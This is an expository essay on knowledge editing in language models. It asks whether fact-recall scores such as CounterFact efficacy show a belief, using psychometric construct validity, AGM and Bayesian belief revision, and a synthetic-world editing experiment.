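# Ripple-effect and portability tests in knowledge editing: does a fact-recall item measure a belief?

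## Edits, beliefs and the two kinds of validity

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing a single fact that a trained language model reproduces, without retraining the model from scratch. Developers want it for facts that go out of date, such as the name of a head of government, and researchers also use it to insert falsehoods and study the effects. The usual check on an edit is to ask the model for the new fact directly. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce the right word after one particular string of text and still give all its old answers elsewhere. Researchers have therefore added reworded questions, questions whose answers follow from the new fact, and questions about other matters whose answers should not change. The question is whether a correct direct answer shows a belief, in the thin sense of a state of the model on which its other answers depend.

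A recurring example in the editing literature is Danielle Darrieux, a French film actress. The first record in CounterFact, a set of 21,919 test records that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changes her mother tongue from French to English. If the edit produced a belief, the model should continue "Danielle Darrieux, a native" with "English", and "La langue maternelle de Danielle Darrieux est" with "l'anglais". Asked which branch of Indo-European her first language belongs to, it should now answer Germanic instead of Romance. It should not complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The model should still identify Léon Blum and Montesquieu as native speakers of French, Tolkien as a native speaker of English, and Darrieux as an actress.

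Her birthplace is harder to judge. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives models' completions of "Danielle Darrieux was born in" before and after a series of edits. The original model continued with the year 1917 and called her one of the most famous French actresses of all time. After editing with DeltaEdit, the method the paper introduces, the model gave Detroit in one sample and London in another. The paper treats this as a success because the model seems to infer an English-speaking country from an English mother tongue. But the edit doesn't entail that. Many children in France grow up speaking English at home, so a model that still placed her birth in France would not be wrong. The new fact only makes an English-speaking birthplace more probable, and a scorer has to decide whether to reward probable conclusions or only those the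 edit entails.

CounterFact itself tends to reward the looser one. The full Darrieux record, which *CollabEdit* (2024) reprints in an appendix, includes "Danielle Darrieux was born in" among the prompts for free text, and Meng and colleagues score that text by its word overlap with articles about subjects who share the new property. A generated biography that begins with her birth in London will score well on that measure.

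### The scores

A fact triple expresses a fact as a subject, relation and object, such as (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French). An edit replaces the object. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) write this as $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$ in their survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. Here $o$ is French and $o^*$, the edit target, is English. The recall item is the one prompt $p$ that the object directly completes, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". Let $P'$ stand for the edited model's probabilities, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

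Efficacy is the share of edits after which the recall item yields the target. In its strict form the target must be the model's most probable answer:

$$\text{Efficacy (exact match)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_{x} P'(x \mid p_i) = o_i^*\big]$$

CounterFact uses a weaker test, in which the new object need only be more probable than the old one:

$$\text{Efficacy (comparison)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[P'(o_i^* \mid p_i) > P'(o_i \mid p_i)\big]$$

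The two scores can differ widely. *CollabEdit*, a study of merging edits made separately by several parties, reports both for the same models. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 99.2% on the comparison and 92.0% on exact match, while the smaller GPT-2 XL scored 89.6% and 58.3%. The study then added conflicting edits, so that one request made Darrieux's mother tongue English and another made it Spanish. On GPT-J, the original targets still ranked above the true objects in 91.2% of cases, but they were the top answer in only 48.8%. For Darrieux, the comparison covers only English and French, so a model that answers "Spanish" can pass it. The comparison's baseline is also above zero, since GPT-2 XL passed it on 22.2% of CounterFact's false facts before any editing.

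Paraphrase generalization applies either test to reworded recall items, averaged over the set $R_i$ of rewordings for edit $i$:

$$\text{Paraphrase generalization} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{q \in R_i}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the edited model answers } q \text{ with } o_i^*\big]$$

CounterFact supplies two rewordings per record, sometimes with an irrelevant sentence in front. One in the record for Danielle Darrieux begins "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies." What counts as a rewording is less settled than the formula suggests. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) gives "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of" as her paraphrase prompt. The original record correctly lists that line as a free-text prompt, because it is about a place and its people, and the right answer could still be French after the edit.

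Specificity, or locality, is the share of facts outside the edit's scope whose answers stay as they were. If $f$ and $f'$ are the answers before and after the edit, and $O_i$ is a sample of prompts outside its scope:

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{x \in O_i}\mathbf{1}\big[f'(x) = f(x)\big]$$

How much damage a test detects depends on which out-of-scope questions it uses. An older question-answering set, zsRE, draws them at random, and Meng and colleagues found that it registered almost no damage. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of them correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after each of seven editing methods. CounterFact therefore uses neighbours, which are other subjects for whom the old object is true. Darrieux's ten neighbourhood prompts concern French speakers such as Blum and François Bayrou, and the model passes each one if "French" remains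 more probable than "English". This again compares only two words, so it can miss a change to a third language.

Portability is accuracy on questions whose answers should change because of the edit. With $L_i$ for the set of such questions and $y_q^*$ for the new correct answer to question $q$:

$$\text{Portability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|L_i|}\sum_{q \in L_i}\mathbf{1}\big[f'(q) = y_q^*\big]$$

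Wang and colleagues describe two common sources of linked questions. One is reversing the relation, so that the question runs from object to subject. The other is adding a further fact about the object. For example, English is a Germanic language and French a Romance one, so the branch of Darrieux's first language has to change too. Their definition requires the model to contain both of those background facts already. A question that chains two or more facts is called a multi-hop question. An edit's ripple effect is the full set of facts that the model must add, change or remove as a result, and portability questions test a sample of that set.

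### How the methods write a fact

Plain fine-tuning trains the model on the new statement until the target becomes probable. In the version Meng and colleagues tested, training changes the weights of one layer and stops early, and a constrained variant also limits how far any weight can move. MEND instead trains a small separate network in advance. This network takes the gradient that fine-tuning on the new fact would have used and converts it into a weight change meant to generalize better. Each edit then takes a fraction of a second.

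ROME belongs to the locate-then-edit family. To find where GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, which spoiled the answer, and then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value. The noise cost the correct answer 18.6 percentage points of probability on average, and restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7. Most of this effect ran through the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers. ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in one such block as a lookup table from keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the block's average internal activity when it reads the subject's name after various random openings. The value $v_*$ is a vector, found by optimization, that makes "English" likely after the recall prompt while keeping completions of "Danielle Darrieux is a" close to what they were. A rank-one update then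 stores the pair:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

$C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and $\Lambda$ is a vector proportional to the difference between $v_*$ and the matrix's previous output. Among all changes that store the new pair, this one disturbs the other stored pairs least.

MEMIT extends the idea to thousands of edits at once and spreads them over several layers, 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL. It computes the output that the last of these layers should produce, then changes each layer in turn to close a share of the remaining gap. With the new keys in a matrix $K$ and the gaps in $R$, the change to a layer's weights is $\Delta = RK^{\top}(C + KK^{\top})^{-1}$. AlphaEdit uses the same method but projects the weight change onto the null space of the keys for facts worth preserving, so the layer returns nearly the same values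 for those keys as before.

An in-context edit leaves the weights alone and states the new fact in the prompt. The method known as IKE adds demonstrations, and *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) prints such a prompt for Darrieux. One demonstration makes Robert Lecourt's mother tongue English and then completes "Robert Lecourt, a native" with "English". Another makes Jan Wils's mother tongue Italian, then turns to Johan Daisne and correctly answers "Dutch". These have the same form as the paraphrase and neighbourhood items. High scores after such a prompt may show only that the model has picked up a pattern of answering. (Synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that presuppose the new fact, is a more recent alternative.)

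Most of the weight-editing methods that Meng and colleagues compared did well on the recall item. The clear exception was Knowledge Neurons, which rewrites the weights of a few neurons that seem to store the fact. It passed on only 28.7% of records. The table gives comparison-test percentages for five of the other methods, with GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records.

| Method | Recall item: new object beats old | Paraphrases: new object beats old | Neighbours: old object beats new |
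|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

These five edited models have nearly the same efficacy scores. MEND trained on CounterFact has the best paraphrase score and the worst neighbourhood score. The obvious explanation is that the edited model prefers "English" for nearly everybody, which isn't a belief about Danielle Darrieux.

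### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists met a version of this problem long ago. They had to show that a score on a depression questionnaire reflects depression and not, say, a habit of choosing the more negative answer. This requires two kinds of validity, and a test can have either without the other. Convergent validity requires scores to agree with other measures of depression and with measures of attributes that theory ties to it. Discriminant validity requires scores to be independent of measures of different attributes.

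Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers examine both at once, in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. It needs at least two attributes ("traits") and at least two ways of measuring each. Every cell holds a correlation between two measures across the people tested. With depression and anxiety, each measured by questionnaire and by interview, a sound set of measures should give this pattern:

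| | Depression, questionnaire | Depression, interview | Anxiety, questionnaire | Anxiety, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, questionnaire | reliability: near 1 | | | |
| Depression, interview | same trait, other method: high | reliability: near 1 | | |
| Anxiety, questionnaire | other trait, same method: low | other trait, other method: lowest | reliability: near 1 | |
| Anxiety, interview | other trait, other method: lowest | other trait, same method: low | same trait, other method: high | reliability: near 1 |

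The key comparison is between the "same trait, other method" cells and the "other trait, same method" cells. If two questionnaires about different things agree better than a questionnaire and an interview about the same thing, the scores mostly reflect the questionnaire format. The design also requires methods that differ, and two self-report forms with similar wording barely do.

The matrix compares a handful of attributes. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a larger structure, the nomological network, which is the set of relations that a theory posits among attributes and between attributes and things one can observe. Trochim's textbook chapter *The Nomological Network* translates the term from the Greek as "lawful network". An attribute gets its meaning from its place in the network, and we have reason to trust a test of it when scores behave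 as the network predicts. For Darrieux's mother tongue, the network would include the branch her language belongs to, the language her parents spoke to her and her place of birth. Some of these links are deductive and others only probable, and the ripple effect, as defined above, consists of the deductive ones.

### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares Cronbach and Meehl's account with two rivals and defends it as the best available for language models.

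On the inferential account, due to Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, a test is valid for a given use if evidence supports the steps from its score to the conclusions people draw. A company that only wants its chatbot to name the new prime minister when a customer asks therefore needs to validate the recall item only for that purpose. Freiesleben objects that the account gives little help in defining the attribute being measured, and such help is badly needed for "belief".

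The causal account of validity is the strictest. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A correlation is not enough, however large. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies the same two conditions to language models. A model may endorse "I worry about the future" with perfect consistency, but this leaves open the prior question of what in the model the score refers to.

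Freiesleben objects to the causal account because nobody has shown what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning or theory of mind as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble them. Research on model internals has mostly explained narrow behaviours, and the nomological account does not require an answer to this question. Freiesleben responds to the complaint that correlations are not enough by arguing that a causal structure, if one exists, would produce correlations, so fit with the nomological network is at least a necessary condition.

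That seems right for reasoning, but the argument is weaker for a single fact. Freiesleben concedes some narrow successes, including mechanisms for facts about places such as Paris, citing the ROME paper. Whether a model holds one fact triple is similarly narrow, and researchers can study what causes it to. But the restoration experiment shows only that certain states mediate the answer to a recall prompt. It doesn't show whether the same states contribute to the answers to other questions, which a belief in the sense used here requires.

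### Reading the editing metrics as validity tests

Most editing papers do not use this vocabulary. They treat the scores as targets that a good editor should hit, so reading them as evidence about what the recall item measures is an interpretation. It is a reasonable one, because Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to distinguish robust storage of a fact from "superficial regurgitation of target words", which is a concern about construct validity in other terms.

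Paraphrases and translations are other methods of measuring the same fact. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) treats them this way in a multitrait-multimethod scheme for language models, although the scheme was built for matters of degree, such as political position, rather than facts with a single right answer. Agreement across rewordings is thus convergent evidence, but often modest evidence. CounterFact, for example, samples its paraphrases from the same small pool of templates as the recall item, so the two methods differ little. Translation changes the method more, but it also tests the model's competence in the second language, so a failure may reflect weakness in that language rather than a missing fact.

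Neighbourhood prompts test discrimination, and CounterFact's repeat the wording of the recall item with a different subject, as Campbell and Fiske would have wanted. "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is", for example, belongs in the "other trait, same method" cell. If the answer becomes "English", the edit has changed what the model does with the template, or with French people in general.

Multi-hop questions provide a different kind of evidence because they test links in a network. To say that Darrieux's first language is Germanic, a model needs the edited fact, the further fact about English, and the ability to combine them. A wrong answer does not show which of these failed. According to Freiesleben, when data and network disagree, the measure may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or both, and the benchmark should usually be suspected first. A researcher testing an edit can narrow down the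 cause by asking the model separately which branch English belongs to, and by checking that the unedited model could work out that Darrieux's first language is Romance. A correct multi-hop answer is stronger evidence than a correct answer to a paraphrase, but it is not conclusive. "Germanic" often appears near "English" in text, so a loose association between Darrieux and things English might produce that answer, just as it might produce the claim that she was born in London.

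How well a reversed question tests an edit depends on the relation. Asking whose mother tongue is English is close to useless as a test of this edit, because hundreds of millions of people are correct answers. Where only one subject fits, the reversed statement follows from the edit, but Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME handles the two directions as separate facts that need separate edits.

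The analogy with psychological testing fails in one respect. Classical validation correlates scores across test-takers, and Freiesleben's proposal for language models correlates them across the models on a leaderboard, whereas an edit intervenes on one model. In some ways this is the better design. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that models of differences between people do not support causal claims about any individual, and an edit is a change within an individual. Editing looks like a direct way to test the causal condition, by varying the attribute and checking whether the score changes with it.

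The editor, however, changes a set of weights, and usually chooses the change by its effect on the recall item. ROME's optimization raises the probability of "English" after that same prompt. Efficacy is then almost guaranteed to rise, whether or not the weights affect the answer through anything like a belief. Lin lists the corresponding hazard for experiments on language models, where a manipulation can shift word associations without producing the intended state. So the recall item works best as a check that the edit took hold, and evidence for a belief has to come from questions that the optimization did not include.

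Efficacy near 100% also creates a statistical problem. If almost every edit passes the recall item, recall varies too little to correlate meaningfully with portability, even if each edit is treated as a test-taker to recover the classical design. It is more informative to take the edits where the model gives the new answer to the recall item and report the share where it also correctly answers the questions that depend on that answer.

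## What a changed belief should change: theory and a synthetic world with known answers

Scoring dependent questions requires an answer key, so somebody has to decide what else would be true if Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue were English. This is an old problem in philosophy, called belief revision. Of the two main theories, AGM deals with beliefs that a person either has or lacks, and Bayesian theory deals with beliefs that come in degrees.

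### Full belief

AGM is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that contains everything its members logically imply. Nobody believes everything their beliefs imply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi took the set to contain what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out.

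An agent can change the set in three ways. In expansion she adds a sentence $p$ with its consequences and removes nothing. In contraction she removes $p$, and as much else as she must for $p$ no longer to follow. In revision she adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it, which amounts to contracting by the negation of $p$ and then expanding by $p$:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To accept that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, the agent first gives up the belief that it isn't. That belief followed from two others, that her mother tongue is French and that she has only one, so the agent must also give up at least one of those. The agent then adds the new sentence and everything that follows from it.

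Some of the six basic postulates for revision resemble editing metrics. Success requires the revised set to contain $p$, much as efficacy requires the new answer to the recall item. Closure requires the set to contain every consequence of its members, including paraphrases and the logical consequences that portability questions test. Specificity has no equally close counterpart. Inclusion and Vacuity, the postulates that limit change, constrain the agent only when the new sentence is consistent with her old beliefs, but a typical test edit contradicts something the model already gets right. An agent could respond to the news about Darrieux by abandoning every belief that the news does not imply and still satisfy all six postulates.

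Gärdenfors's remedy was to rank beliefs by entrenchment. The agent first gives up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, so laws of nature outlast single facts. On this ranking she drops "French" but keeps the generalization that people usually learn their first language from their parents, and so concludes that Darrieux's parents probably spoke English. But the ranking doesn't follow from logic. Two agents can rank their beliefs differently, revise them differently and both satisfy the postulates, so anyone who writes an answer key with one right answer per question has assumed a ranking. The success postulate, which requires the agent to accept the new sentence, is the most disputed, because a reasonable agent may find some sentences too implausible to accept on anyone's word.

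### Degrees of belief

Bayesian theories deal with how strongly an agent believes something, which philosophers call her credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms. Credences should obey the laws of probability, so that 0.7 for rain goes with 0.3 for no rain. And when the agent learns that something is true, she should drop to zero every possibility that it rules out and scale up the rest by a common factor. Richard Jeffrey extended this to evidence that falls short of certainty. If an experience changes her credence in $E$ without settling it, her credences conditional on $E$ and on its negation stay as they were, and her new credence in any other sentence $H$ is

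$$Cr_{\text{new}}(H) = Cr(H \mid E)\,Cr_{\text{new}}(E) + Cr(H \mid \neg E)\,Cr_{\text{new}}(\neg E)$$

Suppose that Arthur Green went to one of two schools, and that 80% of school A's graduates are architects but only 10% of school B's. An agent who is 90% confident that he went to school A, and who knows nothing else about him, should believe that he is an architect to degree

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$$

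If she then gets strong evidence for school B, so that her credence in school A falls to 0.01, this becomes

$$0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.107$$

Green's school doesn't entail his occupation, but when the agent's belief about his school changes, there is a right answer about how far her opinion about his occupation should move. The same is true of Darrieux's birthplace, though the right answer depends on what else the agent knows. Detroit can become more likely than it was and still be much less likely than Bordeaux.

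The two core norms leave the agent's starting credences almost entirely open, and Bayesians disagree about what else should constrain them. Bayesianism and AGM are more closely related than they look. According to Hanti Lin's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* (2022), the AGM axioms began as axioms for how a Bayesian agent's certainties should change, and only later became rules for all-or-nothing belief.

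Quine (1951) went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, arguing that statements about the world are tested against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". When experience conflicts with the whole, a person has to re-evaluate some statements and then others connected with them, but has "much latitude of choice" about which. She can keep any statement if she changes enough of the rest. In practice people change as little as they can, so evidence against brick houses on Elm Street leads them to revise their beliefs about Elm Street and leave physics alone. Quine later called this structure a web of belief. If he is right, an edit's ripple effects depend on what else in the model is held fixed, and a benchmark's author has to choose what that is.

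### When the answer key is at fault

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems. Several imply that a model can fail a ripple test and still have revised its beliefs correctly.

Hase and colleagues illustrate background beliefs with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple is some evidence that ravens are black. How much evidence depends on how many objects remain unobserved. If every raven so far was black and the apple was the last object in the world, it proves the claim, but if billions of objects remain, it is very weak evidence. Two agents who disagree about how many objects exist should therefore give the same apple different weight. Language models can also differ in their background beliefs. Suppose one model associates English-speaking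 actresses in 1930s Paris with London, and another associates them with Montreal. After the Darrieux edit they should give different birthplaces, and under an answer key that accepts only London, the Montreal model will be marked wrong even though it reasoned well from its own beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that accounted for such differences.

A second difficulty is that one new fact can fit many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but it is unclear which of these that is. A test whose answer key gives Obama's nationality as "Canadian" will penalize a model that made Trudeau American instead. Even modest edits can have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer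 lived at 10 Downing Street, several other addresses would be plausible, with little reason to prefer any of them. The consequences of an edit like "the moon is made of cheese" are hard to list at all, because the test's writer would have to decide, for example, what the Apollo astronauts brought back.

Edits also lack context. An editing method typically receives only a prompt and a target, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source, evidence or conversation. Somebody may have moved the tower, or it may always have stood in London. These readings give different answers to the question of which city's 1962 world's fair it was built for. If the tower was moved, the answer is still Seattle. The source also matters because a model that talks to the public should doubt some of what strangers tell it. A test that scores every rejected edit as a failure cannot distinguish sound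 doubt from an editing method that didn't work.

Probable consequences are also hard to label. Suppose a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. Most annotators don't know enough zoology to say what probability the model should then give to the species being venomous, experts may reasonably disagree, and people are bad at putting numbers on uncertain questions. Averaging doesn't always help, because if half the annotators say 5% and half say 60%, the mean of 32.5% is nobody's opinion. Some items lack a single answer even before the edit. In CounterFact, the accepted answer for Tom Hanks's profession is "actor", but Hase and colleagues found thirteen professions listed for him in a Google search.

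Scoring can also misrepresent a model's confidence. A model might express 80% confidence in an album title by giving the title a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability of 1 to an answer that states the title and adds "I am 80% sure of it". A scorer who looks only at the title's probability will mistake the hedged answer for a certain one.

Despite these objections, a model that classes English as Germanic and still calls Darrieux's first language Romance is wrong. The objections are strongest against answer keys that require one particular answer when the edit only makes that answer more likely or leaves several answers possible.

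### An agent, a simulator or a database

If the answer key is right and the model still fails, the meaning of the failure depends on what kind of thing the model is. Hase and colleagues discuss three possibilities. The model may be an agent with a single set of beliefs, which training for truthful answers could encourage. It may be a simulator of the many authors whose text it learned from, in which case any beliefs belong to whichever author it is imitating at the time, a view they take from Jacob Andreas. Or it may work like a database, which stores what people put into it whether or not the entries are consistent.

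They do not derive scores from these hypotheses, but each one suggests a pattern:

| Hypothesis | Paraphrases | Consequences | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with beliefs | High in any wording or setting | High wherever the model has the linking facts and can combine them | High for unrelated facts; related ones change as the evidence warrants |
| Simulator of authors | High in text that resembles the edit, lower when the prompt suggests another author | Right or wrong together within one author's voice | Other subjects keep their answers; the old fact survives in other voices |
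| Database | High if the wording leads to the edited entry | Near zero, unless somebody edits those entries too | High, including for facts that ought to have changed |

The database row assumes a database that only stores entries. A database that also derives some entries from others can propagate a change without believing anything. Belief revision theory itself grew partly out of computer scientists' work on updating databases. Good scores on questions about a change's consequences therefore show that the model's answers depend on a common state, which is the thin sense of belief used here, but they don't show that the model is an agent in any richer sense.

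Low scores are harder to interpret. Hase and colleagues point out that a failure to generalize could be due to the editing method, the model's limited ability to keep its beliefs consistent, or a model that aims to reproduce its training text rather than to be consistent. An agent with beliefs could look exactly like a database after a clumsy edit. Low consequence scores therefore count against a belief in the edited fact, but they don't show whether the model had such beliefs before the edit.

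A researcher could test whether the model is a simulator or a database by asking the same dependent question in several voices, such as a French film encyclopedia and an American fan magazine. A simulator's answers should vary with the voice, while a database should give the same outdated answer in every voice, as long as the question leads to the same entry.

Editing methods may also fail to produce an agent's pattern of belief revision, even in a model capable of it. Most of them make the new answer more probable through a few steps of optimization. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text, and training on human ratings uses a fixed set of labels, so neither clearly teaches a model to revise its opinions as the world changes. More training on next-word prediction may therefore not use whatever capacity for revision the model has. However, Hase and colleagues cite work by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov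 and others in which models learned more readily, during fine-tuning, from sources that had proved informative.

### What would count as a belief

Philosophers have proposed more explicit criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way in which the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark in deciding what to output. They give four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

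- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and probability, and it stays the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output, as one would expect of a belief.

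Coherence covers what paraphrase tests measure, and Use is close to what consequence tests are meant to measure. Use extends beyond recall, as one of their imagined cases shows. A person about to go out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers alter the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false, and the model now recommends the newspaper. The altered state affects practical advice as well as factual answers. If the model only stopped completing the sentence about umbrellas correctly, few would call the altered state a belief.

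Accuracy is an awkward standard for edits because many of them insert falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein treat it as a starting point. Researchers first find a representation that is accurate about settled matters, then use it to look for false beliefs. Accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, they tested probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy. Probes are small classifiers that read truth or falsity from a model's internal activity. These scored over 80% on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60% once the set included negated sentences. They had learned to detect something that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

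The four requirements do not include specificity. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to demand that a model's beliefs stay stable while its weights change, and that seems right for deciding whether a state is a belief. Specificity still matters for whether the recall item is valid, since a model could coherently believe that all French actors grew up speaking English.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, set a different condition, that a belief must aim at truth. A false belief is defective, whereas imagining oneself as head chef of a French restaurant is not defective for being false. Pre-training adjusts a model to predict text, so its internal states are not defective if they predict well, even where the text is wrong. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training generally has no beliefs, however well it represents the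 world. Perception, training for truthfulness, or training on text chosen for being true could give its states the aim of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the inference from what training rewards to how a model works, and point out that evolution selected for reproduction, yet people track the truth some of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria are more useful for the thin sense of belief used here, because they concern what a state does inside the model. Hofweber and colleagues' condition matters more for deciding whether an incoherent model is irrational or not subject to norms of rationality at all.

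Hofweber and colleagues also answer the objection that a model's other answers need not follow from an edit, because an edit is not evidence and the model did not reason its way to the new fact. They accept that an edit is an external modification and that rules for responding to evidence do not apply to it. But they hold that the model's resulting state should be coherent, however the model reached it. This requirement is weaker than the one most benchmarks impose. After the Darrieux edit, for example, a model could restore coherence by treating English as a Romance language. A tester who marks that answer wrong must assume that the model should have kept its old view of English, which is a rule about how beliefs should change and not only about coherence.

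They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a sentence $p$. It uses the probability that the model answers the question "Is it the case that $p$?" with some form of yes or no:

$$cr(p) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

This ignores evasive answers and assumes that the model isn't lying. It gives a second way to measure the belief that the recall item is supposed to reflect, as convergent validity requires. A model might complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and then agree both that her mother tongue is English and that it is French.

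### A world with a known answer key

Hase and colleagues avoided the difficulties of real-world labelling by building a synthetic world in which they could calculate the answers. They took entities and relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and generated sentences in a simple formal language, such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". The ten relations form five pairs, and in each pair the value of the upstream property makes certain values of the downstream property more likely. For example, a subject's school affects her occupation, and her place of birth affects her citizenship. The pairs reflect how often relations occur together rather than causation, so a subject's sport also affects her time zone.

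The corpus is deliberately noisy. Each fact appears in ten plain sentences, at least six of which give the most probable object, and in ten more that label such a claim true or false. The corpus also includes sentences with "and", "or" and "not". It covers 100,000 facts about 47,000 subjects in 204 million tokens (words and word fragments). The researchers trained an 83-million-parameter model on it from scratch for five passes, and the model memorized more than 90% of the facts.

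A separate Bayesian model supplied the answer key. It counts how often the corpus assigns each school to a subject, and how often people from each school have each occupation. It then adds up the possibilities as in the example of Arthur Green:

$$P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{subject}) = \sum_{\text{schools}} P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\,P(\text{school} \mid \text{subject})$$

The calculation treats an edit as a new observation, with just enough weight to bring the probability of the new fact to at least 0.95. If 5% of school A's graduates and 70% of school B's are politicians, the change in Green's school that lowered the probability of "architect" from 0.73 to 0.107 would also raise that of "politician" from 0.115 to about 0.69. The key's top answer would therefore change from "architect" to "politician".

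The team edited the language model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a small addition to existing weight matrices. They restricted the addition to rank one and to the feed-forward blocks, which makes the method very similar to ROME, and trained it for 40 steps on the recall prompt alone. In one of their 5,000 test cases, an edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied to San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation according to the Bayesian calculation changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but did not change her occupation accordingly.

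The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the key, which the Bayesian model recalculates after each edit.

| Question | All edits: before | All edits: after | Edits that change a downstream answer: before | Edits that change a downstream answer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall item | 96 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Same subject, downstream relation | 93 | 76 | 97 | 1 |
| Other subject, edited relation | 92 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
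| Other subject, downstream relation | 92 | 92 | 98 | 98 |

The fall from 97% to 1% is what one would expect if the edit had left the model's downstream answers unchanged, so it is not evidence of damage. The edit changes the correct answer to each of these items, so a model that kept all its old downstream answers would match the new key at most 3% of the time. The 76% across all edits overstates how well the model updates its downstream answers, because half of the edits restate what the corpus already supports, and for many of the others the old downstream answer remains correct.

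The results fit the database pattern: perfect recall, no effect on consequences and almost no effect on other subjects. The experiment could hardly have revealed a simulator, because the researchers organized the documents by subject and gave them no distinct authors. The result still counts heavily against the recall item as a measure of belief. Every edited model in the right-hand columns gave the new answer when asked directly, but almost none gave the answer that should have followed from it according to the key.

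But the answer key can mark a reasonable answer wrong, because it infers a subject's occupation from her school alone. It uses sentences about her own occupation only as evidence about what graduates of that school tend to do. This is correct for anyone who knows that the generator drew each of those sentences afresh from the school's distribution. Another reader, having seen at least six sentences out of ten give the same occupation for one person, might reasonably treat it as a fact about her. Suppose an agent has direct reports of Arthur Green's occupation that are 100 times more likely if he is an architect than if he isn't, whichever school he attended. The agent's credence in "architect" is then about 0.996 while school A seems more likely, and still 0.92 after the switch to school B. The agent should keep the answer "architect", but the key would mark it wrong. About 80% of the corpus's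 facts have no upstream property and have to be memorized one by one, so it is somewhat reasonable for a model to treat occupations the same way. The problem of background beliefs therefore arises again, even though Hase and colleagues designed the experiment to avoid ambiguous answers. They acknowledge that they specified in advance which relations depend on which in their Bayesian model, and that other designs are possible. Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson had earlier compared a model's new probabilities with its own previous ones, which makes more allowance for what the model started with.

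Hase and colleagues do not report whether the unedited model could predict the occupation of a person for whom it had seen only a school. Its 97% on downstream questions could come entirely from memorized sentences about occupations. In that case, its answers did not depend on schools, and no editing method could have changed them by changing a school.

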